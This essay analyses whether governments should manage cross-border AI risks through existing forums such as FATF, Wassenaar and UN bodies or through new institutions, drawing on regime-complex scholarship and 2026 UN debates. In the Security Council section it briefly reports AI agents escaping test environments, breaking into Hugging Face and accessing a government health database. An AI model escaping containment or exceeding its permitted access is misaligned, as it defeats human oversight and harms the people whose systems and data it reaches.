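# Handling AI Risk Through Existing International Coalitions or New Bodies

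## The two options and why the choice is open

Some risks from artificial intelligence cross borders. A gang in one country can use a model trained by a company in another to attack hospitals anywhere, and a government that tightens its rules alone may only push AI development abroad. Governments that want to act together on such a risk can either add it to an arrangement through which they already cooperate or found a new body for AI.

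Governments have both created new bodies and used existing ones to handle other international problems. In 1957 they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, they gave the work on terrorist financing to an existing body, the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, had set up in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money. Both are forums, meaning standing arrangements through which states act together, whether or not they rest on a treaty or have their own staff.

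### What each option looks like in practice

An existing forum usually takes on AI by opening a workstream, which is a defined line of work with people responsible for it and an expected output. A forum that does this is a host forum. The members agree at a regular meeting to put AI on the agenda. A few governments volunteer to lead, their officials draft something (a reporting form, say, or a list of warning signs for banks), and the members adopt it by whatever rule they already use. Nobody has to negotiate who belongs or how to vote, because the members settled that years ago.

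The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023, is a workstream of this sort. It includes a framework for AI developers to report how they manage risk. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the framework was updated in May 2026, around a meeting of digital ministers. The texts that leaders adopted at their Évian summit a month later did not mention the process. A workstream takes little effort to start, but leaders can easily overlook it. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has taken up more technical work. One of its study groups works on AI benchmarks, and a testing workshop at the agency's Geneva summit in July built on the results.

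To create a new body, governments must first negotiate a founding text that settles what the body may do, who may join, how members make decisions and who pays. They then sign the text and, if it is a treaty, ratify it through their own legal procedures. After that, the body still needs a headquarters, a director and staff. China is taking this approach with its World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026.

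A new body can be lightweight, though. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on the supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, with a non-binding declaration. The State Department coordinates it and offers money from an American fund for its first projects. Tanner and colleagues report that it had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026.

The two options can also be combined. The UN General Assembly, which has met since 1946, recently created two new bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

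### Four kinds of host forum

Four kinds of existing forum deal with harms that AI could make worse, so they are candidates to host AI work. Each is an issue-specific coalition, whose members joined to deal with one problem.

- **Ransomware.** The Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the United States convened in 2021, brings together governments that want to stop criminals from locking up victims' computers and demanding payment. Members share information about attacks and try to cut off the money.
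- **Financial crime.** The Financial Action Task Force writes the standards that countries follow against money laundering and terrorist financing. They take hold mostly at banks, which have to know who their customers are and report suspicious payments.
- **Export control.** Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996, agree on lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military or criminal uses. Each government then decides for itself whether a company may ship a listed item abroad.
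- **Nonproliferation.** States that join the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency does related work on nuclear material, and sends inspectors to the sites.

Where an official should take an AI problem depends largely on each forum's control point, the place where its rules can take effect. The Task Force works through banks, Wassenaar through export licences, and the biological weapons treaty, at least on paper, through laboratories. The ransomware coalition works through its members' police and cyber agencies and through ransom payments.

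### Treaty bodies, standard-setters and informal coalitions

Forums also differ in what they can make a state do. A treaty body rests on an agreement that binds its parties in international law, so if one state breaks it, the others may respond with formal complaints or sanctions. This makes treaties less flexible, since a new obligation usually needs an amendment, and an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it. Binding law also does not guarantee that anyone checks compliance. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have gone decades without agreeing on an inspection system like the one for nuclear material.

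A standard-setting body has less legal authority but can sometimes put more pressure on governments. The recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force become law only where a parliament or regulator adopts them. But countries review one another's laws and practice under its procedures, and the Task Force publishes the names of those that fall short. Banks then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, so a government that ignores the recommendations can lose money even though it never signed them.

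An informal coalition, such as the Counter Ransomware Initiative or Pax Silica, is not based on a treaty. Its members issue statements, share information and run exercises together, and they face no legal consequences if they do nothing. But a few willing governments can start work without waiting for parliamentary approval.

Wassenaar is somewhere in between. It is not a treaty, and members cannot punish another member for granting licences too freely. But they write the common lists into their own export laws, which make it an offence for a company to export a listed item without a licence. Changes to the lists require consensus, so any one member can block them.

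### The four tests

Power is one consideration. Four tests help an official judge whether a forum suits a particular AI risk, and they also apply to a new body.

**Membership** concerns whether a forum includes the states that must act on a risk. The measure is coverage, the share of those states that are members, because the total number of members can mislead. The UN's scientific panel, as cited by Tanner and colleagues, attributes roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers to the United States and roughly 15% to China. For a risk that arises in training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a channel between those two states would reach most of the problem, while a forum of a hundred states without them would miss most of it. AI-assisted fraud requires much wider membership, because police and regulators in a great many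 countries have to act.

**Expertise** means that the people in the forum know enough about both AI and the harm. The same office rarely has both kinds of knowledge. A biosecurity official can tell which laboratory procedure is dangerous but may be unable to find out whether a model will explain it to a stranger, while an AI evaluator may get the procedure out of the model without knowing whether it would work. A forum can hire or borrow the experts it lacks, so how easily it can do that also matters.

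**Speed** is the time a forum takes to get from a warning to a change that people outside it would notice. The UN panel estimates that the capacity of AI agents on software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that pace, capacity grows three- to eightfold between annual meetings. For a new body, the time also includes negotiation and ratification before its first decision.

A forum's mandate is the set of subjects and powers that its founding text or its members have given it. **Mandate creep** is growth in a forum's tasks beyond what its tools, staff or members' consent can support. The test is how AI work would affect the forum's existing job, for instance whether it would draw staff away or start a quarrel among members who had previously agreed.

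### Why the question is live in December 2026

No international body has authority over the others on AI. Scholars call such a set of overlapping forums a regime complex, and the one for AI is still forming. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of the UN's autumn meetings from a research centre at New York University, describes movement on three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's own new processes, which are open to every member. Interest is widespread. By the UN count that the Center cites, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier. The UN News preview in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to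 respond* (2026) puts the number of leaders who raised concerns about AI that week at 135. Both figures are about two-thirds of the speakers.

#### The Security Council, 23 September

During that week France, which held the presidency of the UN Security Council, called a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI, chaired by its foreign minister. The Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto. Unlike the General Assembly, it can make decisions on peace and security that bind every UN member. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council had never before met specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI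 agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

France argued for using an existing mandate. It said AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain and therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He meant other forums as well as the Council, so his objection would also apply to an existing forum that started to govern AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records that the American delegation had already objected to a resolution in the General Assembly's previous session as a step toward "a global governance regime". China's ambassador took the opposite position in the Council, and Beijing was by then well advanced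 in setting up a cooperation organisation of its own.

#### The Barbados call, 23 November

Two months later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a special summit on AI safety that the UN and Barbados co-hosted in Bridgetown. The UN's own news report, carried by allAfrica (2026), quotes him asking member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". The AFP dispatch in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), reports that he went further and asked states to develop such a framework "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. The second request is far harder to meet, because states would have to finish a text within twelve months rather than only open talks.

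Guterres wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support so that every country could implement them. He also asked for openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The list doesn't settle who should do the work, so states could adopt it as common rules for existing forums to apply or as the founding text of a new agency.

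His other remarks also support both options. He said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are not adequately equipped for a shift of power from states to a few companies. But he also insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented, and noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly said that small states often have no say in rules that affect them.

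France offered a narrower model at the same summit. President Emmanuel Macron said by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. AFP, in a dispatch in The Express Tribune, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream", with the United States and China both seeking the upper hand.

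#### The committee vote, 25 November

News came on 25 November that the General Assembly's Second Committee had approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The committee handles economic and financial questions, and every UN member has a seat on it. The draft was approved even though 104 of the 183 delegations that took part voted against it or abstained.

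The draft was modest. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it would confirm that the UN has a role in convening states on civilian AI for development, and it addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador to the UN, said the draft's backers want a digital future free of dictates from certain countries and corporations (Алешин, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, in the Russian state outlet Vesti).

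Most of the reported objections concerned procedure and mandates more than AI. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Russia replied that the draft created no duplicate processes. Some states that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the Dialogue's second session.

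The 57 votes against are therefore poor evidence that 57 states want the UN to stay out of AI. Earlier in the year, the General Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed, according to the United Nations record. The dispute over which forum should handle which subject also extended beyond AI. When the same committee took up a draft on trade, the United States argued that such discussions belonged in forums such as the World Trade Organization, not in the General Assembly.

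The Russian draft next goes to the full General Assembly, whose resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to take up his call. The UN had not yet chosen that successor when Guterres spoke in Bridgetown. The Global Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

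## The general arguments for extending and for creating

Governments had to choose between existing forums and new ones long before AI, and political scientists have studied how they choose. Their theories mostly predict what states will do, but writers on AI have used these theories to argue about what states should do.

### Use, select, change, create

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal, in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce* (2013), describe four things states can do when a new problem comes up. They can use the forum already expected to handle it, as governments would by taking a new virus such as SARS to the World Health Organization. Where several forums could plausibly take the problem, they can select one, as with a North American trade dispute that could go to the regional trade agreement or to the World Trade Organization (WTO). If no forum fits well enough, states can change one,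 by which they mean rewriting its higher-order rules, such as its founding treaty. Or they can create a new institution.

Most AI governance work so far uses existing institutions as they are. The G7, for example, started the Hiroshima AI Process without amending anything. Writing AI duties into the Biological Weapons Convention would change an existing institution, while China's World AI Cooperation Organization is a new one.

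The order matters because Jupille and colleagues assume bounded rationality, which means that decision-makers see only some of their options and settle for the first one that is good enough. They begin with the forum they have and consider the next step, which takes more effort and carries more risk, only if the present one falls below some minimum. Standard theories of cooperation instead assume that a state works out where every possible institution would lead and picks the best.

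Suppose an existing forum could prevent half of the harm from some AI risk and a new body could prevent three-quarters. A state that weighed every option would consider whether preventing the extra quarter justified the money and effort of building the new body, but a state that accepted any option preventing at least 40% of the harm would use the existing forum without making that comparison.

Jupille and colleagues therefore expect using an existing institution to be the most common choice. They expect creating a new one to be rare and slow, and most likely after a breakdown or a major crisis, as when governments founded NATO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund around the end of the Second World War. Merchants in Egypt were calling for an international system to settle trade disputes by the middle of the nineteenth century, but the Mixed Courts, which states set up in response,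 opened only in 1876. In the book's last chapter, Jupille and colleagues report that their cases confirm how long existing arrangements last and how much they shape what comes next. The cases all come from commerce, though they think the theory applies more widely.

This is a forecast, not advice. "Good enough" depends on where officials set the minimum, and a forum can look adequate for years because nothing has tested it. *How States Cooperate*, Tsingou's (2014) review of the book, lists more practical reasons for moving to the next step: the existing institution may be unwilling to take on the issue or unable to adapt to it.

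### When several forums share a subject

Raustiala and Victor's *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004) coined the term "regime complex" and applied it to the rules for seeds and plant genes. For most of history, anyone could take and use a plant's genes. In the twentieth century, breeding and then genetic engineering made those genes more valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on what they developed, and developing countries with many wild species wanted ownership of those species. The rules developed in five separate sets of agreements, none of which outranks the others.

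Raustiala and Victor made four predictions about such a setting, and the case largely supported them. Existing rules limit what states can write next. States look for the forum that suits them best, a practice called forum shopping. The forums' rules then conflict, mostly at the boundaries between forums. Since nobody can settle every conflict in advance, states adopt vague wording, see how it works in practice and rewrite it later.

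The dispute over who owns plant genetic resources shows how forum shopping works. In 1983 developing countries, which held a majority in the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, won an undertaking that made all plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States, and to a lesser extent the European Union, took the subject to the trade talks that produced the WTO, where they could tie patent protection to access to their markets. Developing countries then wrote their own demands into the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. The WTO and the convention had broadly the same member states, but trade ministers dominated the WTO and environment ministers dominated the convention, and their rules diverged. Officials comparing forums should therefore consider which ministries represent the member states, as well as how many states belong.

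Some of the clashes were deliberate. States write a rule in one forum that contradicts a rule in another to force everyone to renegotiate, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency. Clashes between rules can take a long time to resolve. International gene banks had always been open to all, but the 1992 convention gave states rights over the samples. The banks tried ignoring the new rules, then keeping older and newer samples apart, which was expensive because a modern crop variety may descend from dozens of strains. States settled the matter with a new treaty about ten years later.

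The pace of the talks also matters for AI. The narrow, specialized forum moved fast when the main players agreed and did little when they disagreed. Broad negotiations with a public deadline usually produced a text, but the text tended to be vague and to conflict with other rules. This evidence comes from a single case, which the paper calls unusually intricate.

*The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) explains why regime complexes, or sets of overlapping international institutions, keep forming. It cites a count of more than 2,400 intergovernmental organizations, so almost any new body will overlap with existing ones. A new body for AI would therefore join the regime complex. It could replace the complex only if states agreed to give it authority over the other forums, which they seldom do.

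### What writers on AI propose

In the Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* (2023), Maas and Villalobos set out the options for governments. A government can regulate at home and rely on the effects spreading abroad, apply existing international law to AI unchanged, or adapt existing institutions. It can also help create a new institution, either modelled on an older one or without precedent. Maas and Villalobos review 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sort them by function, such as building scientific agreement, enforcing restrictions or responding to emergencies. They focus on new institutions because these might better suit the novelty and stakes of advanced AI, but they warn that such proposals often underestimate how strongly current trends push states towards existing arrangements.

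*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) starts from the functions that need to be performed. It sketches an expert commission on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI, an organization that would set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to the technology, and a joint research project on safety. When it was written, there was early work on AI standards but little help with implementing them and little oversight. The paper leaves open whether new or existing institutions should perform these functions, and the Financial Action Task Force is among its models for the standard-setter. These gaps do not by themselves justify new bodies, since one must also show that no existing body could fill them.

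Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, climate and other regimes to examine how much of AI governance to put under one global institution. Centralizing brings power. The WTO, for example, is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Centralizing also saves money, since states pay for one secretariat and travel to one set of meetings. But central bodies take long to set up, can adapt badly afterwards, and face a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could be better than many forums, while a badly designed one could be worse. For the time being, they recommended monitoring whether the existing forums contradict each other, coordinate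 and fill gaps.

### The cost of extending and of creating

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, make the fullest case for strengthening existing forums. They see two obstacles to cooperation on AI. States trust each other less because they treat the technology as a source of advantage over one another, and the international institutions that might help are hampered by growing numbers of participants, overlapping mandates and habits that are hard to change. They therefore think that a new central body is unlikely and that governments would do better to align the goals of existing forums and share information between them. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries with a record of work on AI, could supply expert guidance for now, ideally at the request of the more representative G20.

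Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as their precedent. After the Copenhagen conference of 2009 failed to produce a meaningful global deal, governments relied less on one central bargain and more on action by many states, cities and companies. Roberts and colleagues admit that rivalry between states is a bigger problem in AI than in climate.

The claim that existing forums are cheaper assumes that the extension is small, so that the host forum already has roughly the right members, staff and legal powers. If states have to rewrite the founding rules, they face much the same negotiation and ratification as for a new treaty, and must also deal with the old members' habits. *Foundations for the future* (Stix 2021) suggests that building a new body might then be "quicker, cheaper and more effective". Alter and Raustiala give the example of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and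 Malaria. States created it in 2000 as a more flexible alternative to the World Health Organization, which had existed since 1948, and made it friendlier to the private sector. Neither source compares actual costs, so the Global Fund shows that states sometimes prefer to build a new body, but not that building one was cheaper.

The premise can also fail because AI workstreams that take few resources from each forum may take many in total. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate organizations have to compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts, and that smaller states and civil society groups have to follow all the meetings. Taking part in ten small extensions could cost a poor country more than joining one new agency.

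Extensions that take little effort may also change very little. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Roberts and colleagues report that, in the period after adoption, fewer than a quarter worked with the agency to put its policy tools into practice, and the rest faced no consequences.

### Whether a new body escapes old quarrels

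A new body has no history of broken promises or of members using its rules to block others. How much this helps depends on whether the conflict comes from the old forum or from relations between the states themselves.

Some disputes are about the institution itself. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank still give special roles to the United States and its European allies, which no longer match the distribution of power. Alter and Raustiala argue that rising powers may prefer a new institution, where they have more influence, to a long fight to reform an old one. Their example is China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The United States tried to undermine it, but the bank pledged $1.7 billion in loans in 2016, its first year of operation.

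Creating a new forum would not remove the rivalry between states. At the first Security Council meeting on AI, in July 2023, China's delegate said that American export controls on chips were damaging the prospects for cooperation. Those controls would be just as much of an obstacle in a new body. Cihon and colleagues similarly suggest that the real problem may be geopolitical, in which case a central institution would only add another layer to it.

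A new body can also become a source of conflict itself. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) interpret China's organization as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build institutions to contest the rules of the established ones. They coded fifteen AI institutions and agreements by how open their membership is and by what they emphasize. Positive scores mean more weight on sovereignty, development and openness, and negative scores mean more weight on rights and safety. The G7's process scored −1.5 and the planned Chinese organization +2. The researchers concluded that no existing multilateral body was open to every state, without a test of values, and also put development first.

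The formula adds three themes and subtracts two, so a text that stressed all five equally would score +1 and appear to lean toward China's position. UNESCO's recommendation scored exactly +1. UNESCO has universal membership, and its recommendation received the same top mark for development as the Chinese plan, so whether China's position is vacant depends on the cutoff chosen. But the gap between China's plan and the G7's process is too wide for the formula alone to explain.

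Founders can avoid quarrels more simply by leaving out the states they quarrel with. Cihon and colleagues cite a defence of this approach from climate policy, where some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a small group led by the United States, helped by getting around the deadlock in the UN talks and securing voluntary commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For AI, this approach would reduce coverage, since a body without China may run smoothly but have no influence over Chinese developers.

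### Forum shopping and the case for many forums

Critics of fragmentation worry that states and companies will take each question to whichever forum has the least demanding requirements. Roberts and colleagues count four bodies that have already worked on AI standards, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Telecommunication Union, and say that this lets companies shop around.

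This worry is justified only if the forums are substitutes and joining the weaker one frees a state from the stricter one's demands. Neither is always true. A government that joins an AI safety process with no means of enforcement escapes very little if its banks must still follow the Task Force's standards to do business abroad. Some states and campaigners also shop for stricter rules. The United States moved patents to the trade talks because it wanted more protection for them. Campaigners against landmines, frustrated with the UN's forum on conventional weapons, got their ban through a separate treaty signed in Ottawa, and opponents of autonomous weapons have threatened to do the same. Power matters, since the United States has led most successful moves of this kind, according to Cihon and colleagues.

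In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Klein and Patrick argue for several institutions with different members. They say AI governance needs progress on several issues at once, from scientific assessment to military use, and no single institution is suited to all of them. Having several lets governments decide who should take part on each issue and start with declarations and voluntary norms, without waiting for treaties. Klein and Patrick want existing institutions to do most of the work, with new ones for some functions. They concede that such a regime complex leaves gaps and duplicated effort, and that dissatisfied states can set up rival bodies. To address the gaps, they propose that countries agree on a set of principles from the start.

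Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings commentary, and treat the overlap as an advantage. They call efforts to consolidate AI governance "premature" and compare the many forums to the internet, where traffic takes another route when one link fails. In their view, some initiatives will work and others will not, and governments can learn from both. They note that a loose set of organizations has kept the internet's technical systems running without a central authority, though engineers later had to add security and privacy.

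The comparison holds only if another forum picks up the work when one fails, and if the failure does little harm in the meantime. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Guey and colleagues report that Geith and co-authors, who coded more than a hundred AI institutions for a 2025 study, found them only weakly differentiated by function, which suggests that forums may not divide up the work by themselves. Contradictions between policies can also last for decades. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments encouraged industry to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with others that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases, and they took almost three decades to agree on a correction. The second condition depends on the risk. Governments can learn from a failed experiment in reporting AI-assisted fraud, but even one failed experiment in keeping weapons instructions out of a model's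 answers may do too much harm.

The many meetings also favour rich states, which can send experts to all of them. Alter and Raustiala add that responsibility becomes harder to assign, because leaders can take credit for joining an institution and then blame it, or a related one, when nothing happens.

The WTO discourages forum shopping because its members want the market access that comes with membership. To do the same, a central AI body would need to offer something states valued as much, such as access to advanced models or chips. Otherwise, governments could ignore it as easily as they ignore a voluntary code.

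### Early mistakes

Cihon and colleagues warn most strongly that states could lock in a bad design. Large institutions take a long time to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts of 26% in eight months, but in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. Climate negotiators spent three years on the Kyoto Protocol, which then took another eight to enter into force. Once an institution exists, its members may find it hard to reform, and a public failure could discredit better proposals that come later.

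This argument assumes that governments know too little about AI to design a good institution now and will find it hard to correct the design later. Jupille and colleagues give some support to the second assumption. They found that states agreed fairly quickly on a new institution when they could not foresee how badly it might treat them, but that later attempts to modify it were inevitable and contentious. This is a reason to expect disputes over changing an AI institution, but it also favors founding one early, before each state has worked out what it stands to lose.

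Founders of a new body can make early mistakes easier to correct by writing in expiry dates, regular renegotiation or separate modules that members can replace one at a time, as Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest. Existing forums also carry early mistakes, from when they were designed for other problems. Stix notes that deciding not to build a new institution can also limit governments' later options. While diplomats wait for better knowledge, companies and leading states settle many questions in practice.

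A founding text can also lock in weak obligations. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. The United States joined but later left. An AI treaty that needed both the United States and China would face the same pressure to keep its terms weak.

Starting small is one way to lower the risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a sequence of four institutions: national rules for frontier AI, an international AI agency, an agreement to control AI chips, and an American-led partnership with allies to develop frontier models. It suggests creating them through incremental steps that build on existing work. The International Atomic Energy Agency also grew in stages, and gained substantial powers only after governments concluded the Non-Proliferation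 Treaty in 1968, eleven years after its founding.

Roberts and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model fits AI at all, because AI has no physical bottleneck like nuclear material. The proposal to track chips rests on the opposite premise, that frontier developers need large numbers of advanced chips and that governments can track where they go. If so, a new agency would have a control point. If developers can get dangerous capabilities with few chips, or copy them from models that anyone can download, the case for such an agency is much weaker.

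### Whether states will do either

All these arguments assume that enough governments want to cooperate. Chesterman (2026) questions that assumption in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's 2025 book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance*. Maas rejects the search for a single blueprint and sees possibilities in a fragmented system that keeps changing. Chesterman objects that Maas writes a great deal about what "we" should do and too little about who has the power and the incentive to do it. States can regulate markets and chips, but a few companies decide what to build and when to release it. Chesterman also thinks that major new institutions require a crisis. He was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, and he recalls that when the UN discussed the matter at its 2024 Summit of the Future, there was neither appetite nor money for anything ambitious.

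*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar objection from critics of a nuclear-style agency, that governments have no shared view of AI's dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima. Yet governments signed the founding agreement of China's organization without a disaster on that scale, about a year after Beijing announced the organization in July 2025. Dissatisfaction with the existing forums may be enough to found a body, but it is unclear whether it is enough to make one work. In June 2026, shortly before the signing, Guey and colleagues gave the organization one point out of five for its charter, secretariat, budget, voting rules and membership.

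*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that a regime complex describes commercial AI reasonably well, since standards bodies and regulators work on a common problem, but that military AI programmes and chip controls belong to opposed security systems that no improvement in institutional design would bring together. If so, neither Roberts's stronger coordination nor Ho's new organizations would extend to military AI or chip controls.

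Rivals can cooperate on some AI risks they both want to avoid, even where a general agreement is out of reach. Kerry and colleagues observe that the United States and China supported each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, and that their otherwise tentative bilateral work was most concrete on preventing autonomous weapons from starting a conflict that neither wants. Countries can then choose a forum to suit each risk.

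## Matching an AI risk to a forum's powers

An official deciding where to take an AI risk should start with the harm and choose the institution last. Much of the debate in 2023 was instead about whether AI needed its own version of the nuclear agency, or of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets common rules for air travel. That October, Microsoft invited experts on such bodies to a workshop, and it concluded in *Global Governance* (2024) that the better question was which functions AI governance needs. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in how governments answer, but Klein and Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, also start from functions.

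### Harm, function, control point

A useful description of a harm includes who does what to whom, and how. "AI-enabled fraud" is too broad to assign to anyone. "A criminal uses an AI-generated face to open a bank account under a false name" is specific enough because it already suggests who might stop it.

The official then decides which function would reduce the harm. Most of what governments want from a forum falls into five functions. Members can share information, such as warnings about a new method of attack. They can set standards that banks, companies or regulators in each member state then apply. They can restrict supply by agreeing to withhold a product from certain buyers. They can send inspectors to check what a state or company is doing. And they can respond together to incidents still under way, for instance by freezing stolen money. Microsoft, Klein and Patrick also list spreading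 AI's benefits to poorer countries, but that addresses unequal access and requires money and computing power more than rules.

Each way of handling an AI risk requires something different of a forum. Sharing information takes trust and a secure channel. A standard needs national regulators who will enforce it, and a supply restriction fails if one major supplier stays out. Inspectors need a legal right to enter the sites they inspect. Incident response needs people on duty who can act without first calling a meeting.

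The last test is whether the harm must pass through a control point, meaning a place where someone already bound by the forum's rules could recognise it.

The bank account passes this test. The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already require banks to identify their customers from reliable, independent sources. FATF's study *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2025) describes how criminals in one jurisdiction merged stolen identity documents with suspects' own details and used the resulting "hybrid" identities to open accounts and get past facial recognition. The function needed is a standard for checking identity, and the control point is the bank's decision whether to accept a customer. Banks answer to supervisors for these checks, which can include testing that a live person is in front of the camera and looking for signs that a face alone would not reveal, such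 as several customers using the same device.

A small change in the crime can move the control point. In another case from the same study, criminals staged a video conference with deepfaked executives and persuaded a company's finance chief to send $25 million to a fraudulent account. The instruction came from a genuine customer, so a better identity check by the company's bank would not have stopped the payment. The bank that held the receiving account had a better chance of noticing something wrong. After the transfer, the useful function was incident response, and the authorities froze part of the money.

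A Task Force standard would not help if a company trained a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. Banks handle the company's payments for chips, electricity and salaries, but those payments look the same whether the model turns out dangerous or harmless, so even under the strictest standard bank staff would have nothing to check. This harm calls for inspection, in the form of testing before release, and perhaps limits on the supply of chips. That means acting at the data centre, at the chip supplier and on the developer's decision to release.

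The places where AI is developed don't stay useful as control points for long. Klein and Patrick note that a handful of countries develop the most advanced systems and chips, so a few governments could reach the developers. They also note that access to many models can't easily be contained within borders. Once a developer lets anyone download a model, governments can no longer control that model through the data centre where it was trained. A forum that takes up the problem only after release has to act at a later stage, for example at the laboratories that sell genetic material or in public health.

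One AI system can create work for several forums. If somebody sells a weapon made with an AI model's help, the proceeds may reach a bank and fall under the Financial Action Task Force's rules. The Task Force would then be a reasonable host for work on the proceeds, but not for work on how the model is trained.

### From agenda item to treaty amendment

A forum with a suitable control point may still need new authority to use it. The table lists ways to get that authority, from least to most demanding. Voting rules differ between forums, so the middle column gives the usual one.

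| Route | Who must agree | What binds members afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda item | Members, when they adopt the agenda that the chair or secretariat proposes | Nothing |
| Report | Members, if it is to carry the forum's name | Nothing |
| Workstream | Members, plus a few governments willing to lead | The task and deadline, for those who took them on |
| Guidance | Members, often by consensus | Nothing new, though regulators may use it to judge whether a firm meets existing duties |
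| Amended list or standard | Members, by consensus in FATF and Wassenaar | A political commitment, which binds companies once national law includes it |
| Binding decision | As many members as the founding treaty requires | The decision itself, usually even for members that voted against it |
| Treaty amendment | Enough states to adopt the text, then each state by ratifying it | The new text, for the states that ratify, once enough have done so |

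The Task Force's work on deepfakes shows how far the lighter routes can go. Members discussed AI at a roundtable during their June 2025 meetings, and in October their decision-making plenary approved the deepfake study. FATF (2025) had described it as a set of cases for countries and companies to consider as they strengthen their safeguards. In March 2026 Singapore's Ministry of Law sent the study to the dealers it regulates, as recorded in its notice *FATF Publications* (2026). None of these steps required a change in law. In February 2026 the Task Force also published a paper on how countries can use existing standards to address cyber-enabled fraud.

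This was enough to start with because the duty to identify customers already existed, as did a recommendation that firms assess the risks of new technologies. The Task Force had also issued guidance in 2020 on when to rely on digital identity systems. A bank can use a report about deepfakes to help carry out a duty it already has. AI developers would have no such duty to apply a report about dangerous training runs to if it came from a forum whose members had placed no duties on them.

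Even an amended standard depends on governments to apply it. ANI's *FATF Warns Criminals Exploit Gaps in Virtual Asset Rules, Urges Action* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 83% of the jurisdictions surveyed had passed laws for the "Travel Rule", which requires crypto firms to pass on who is sending and receiving money, but many were still working out how to apply it.

Few forums can make binding decisions, because states must first grant that power in a treaty. The UN Security Council has it for threats to peace, and France argues that AI falls within the Council's existing mandate. If it does, the Council could make binding decisions on AI risks, but the United States alone could block them with its veto.

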